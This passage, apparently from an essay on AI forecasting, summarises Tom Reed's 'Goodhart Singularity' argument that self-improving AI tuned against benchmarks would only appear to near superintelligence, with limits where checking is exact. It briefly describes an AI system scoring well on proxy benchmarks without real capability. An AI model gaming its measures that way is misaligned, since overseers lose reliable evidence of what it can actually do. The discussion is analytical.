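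Proxy failure can also be a reason to expect slower progress. Tom Reed argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence across all domains, because an isolated system that improves itself against benchmarks would only appear to be approaching superintelligence. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity" and expects real progress to require slow, expensive use of AI in the world. His argument depends on the proxy gap, since even a system that could generate unlimited fresh test items would lack a reliable way to judge many kinds of work. The argument is weaker where checking is nearly exact, as with formal proofs, and a system that excelled only in such areas could still be dangerous.
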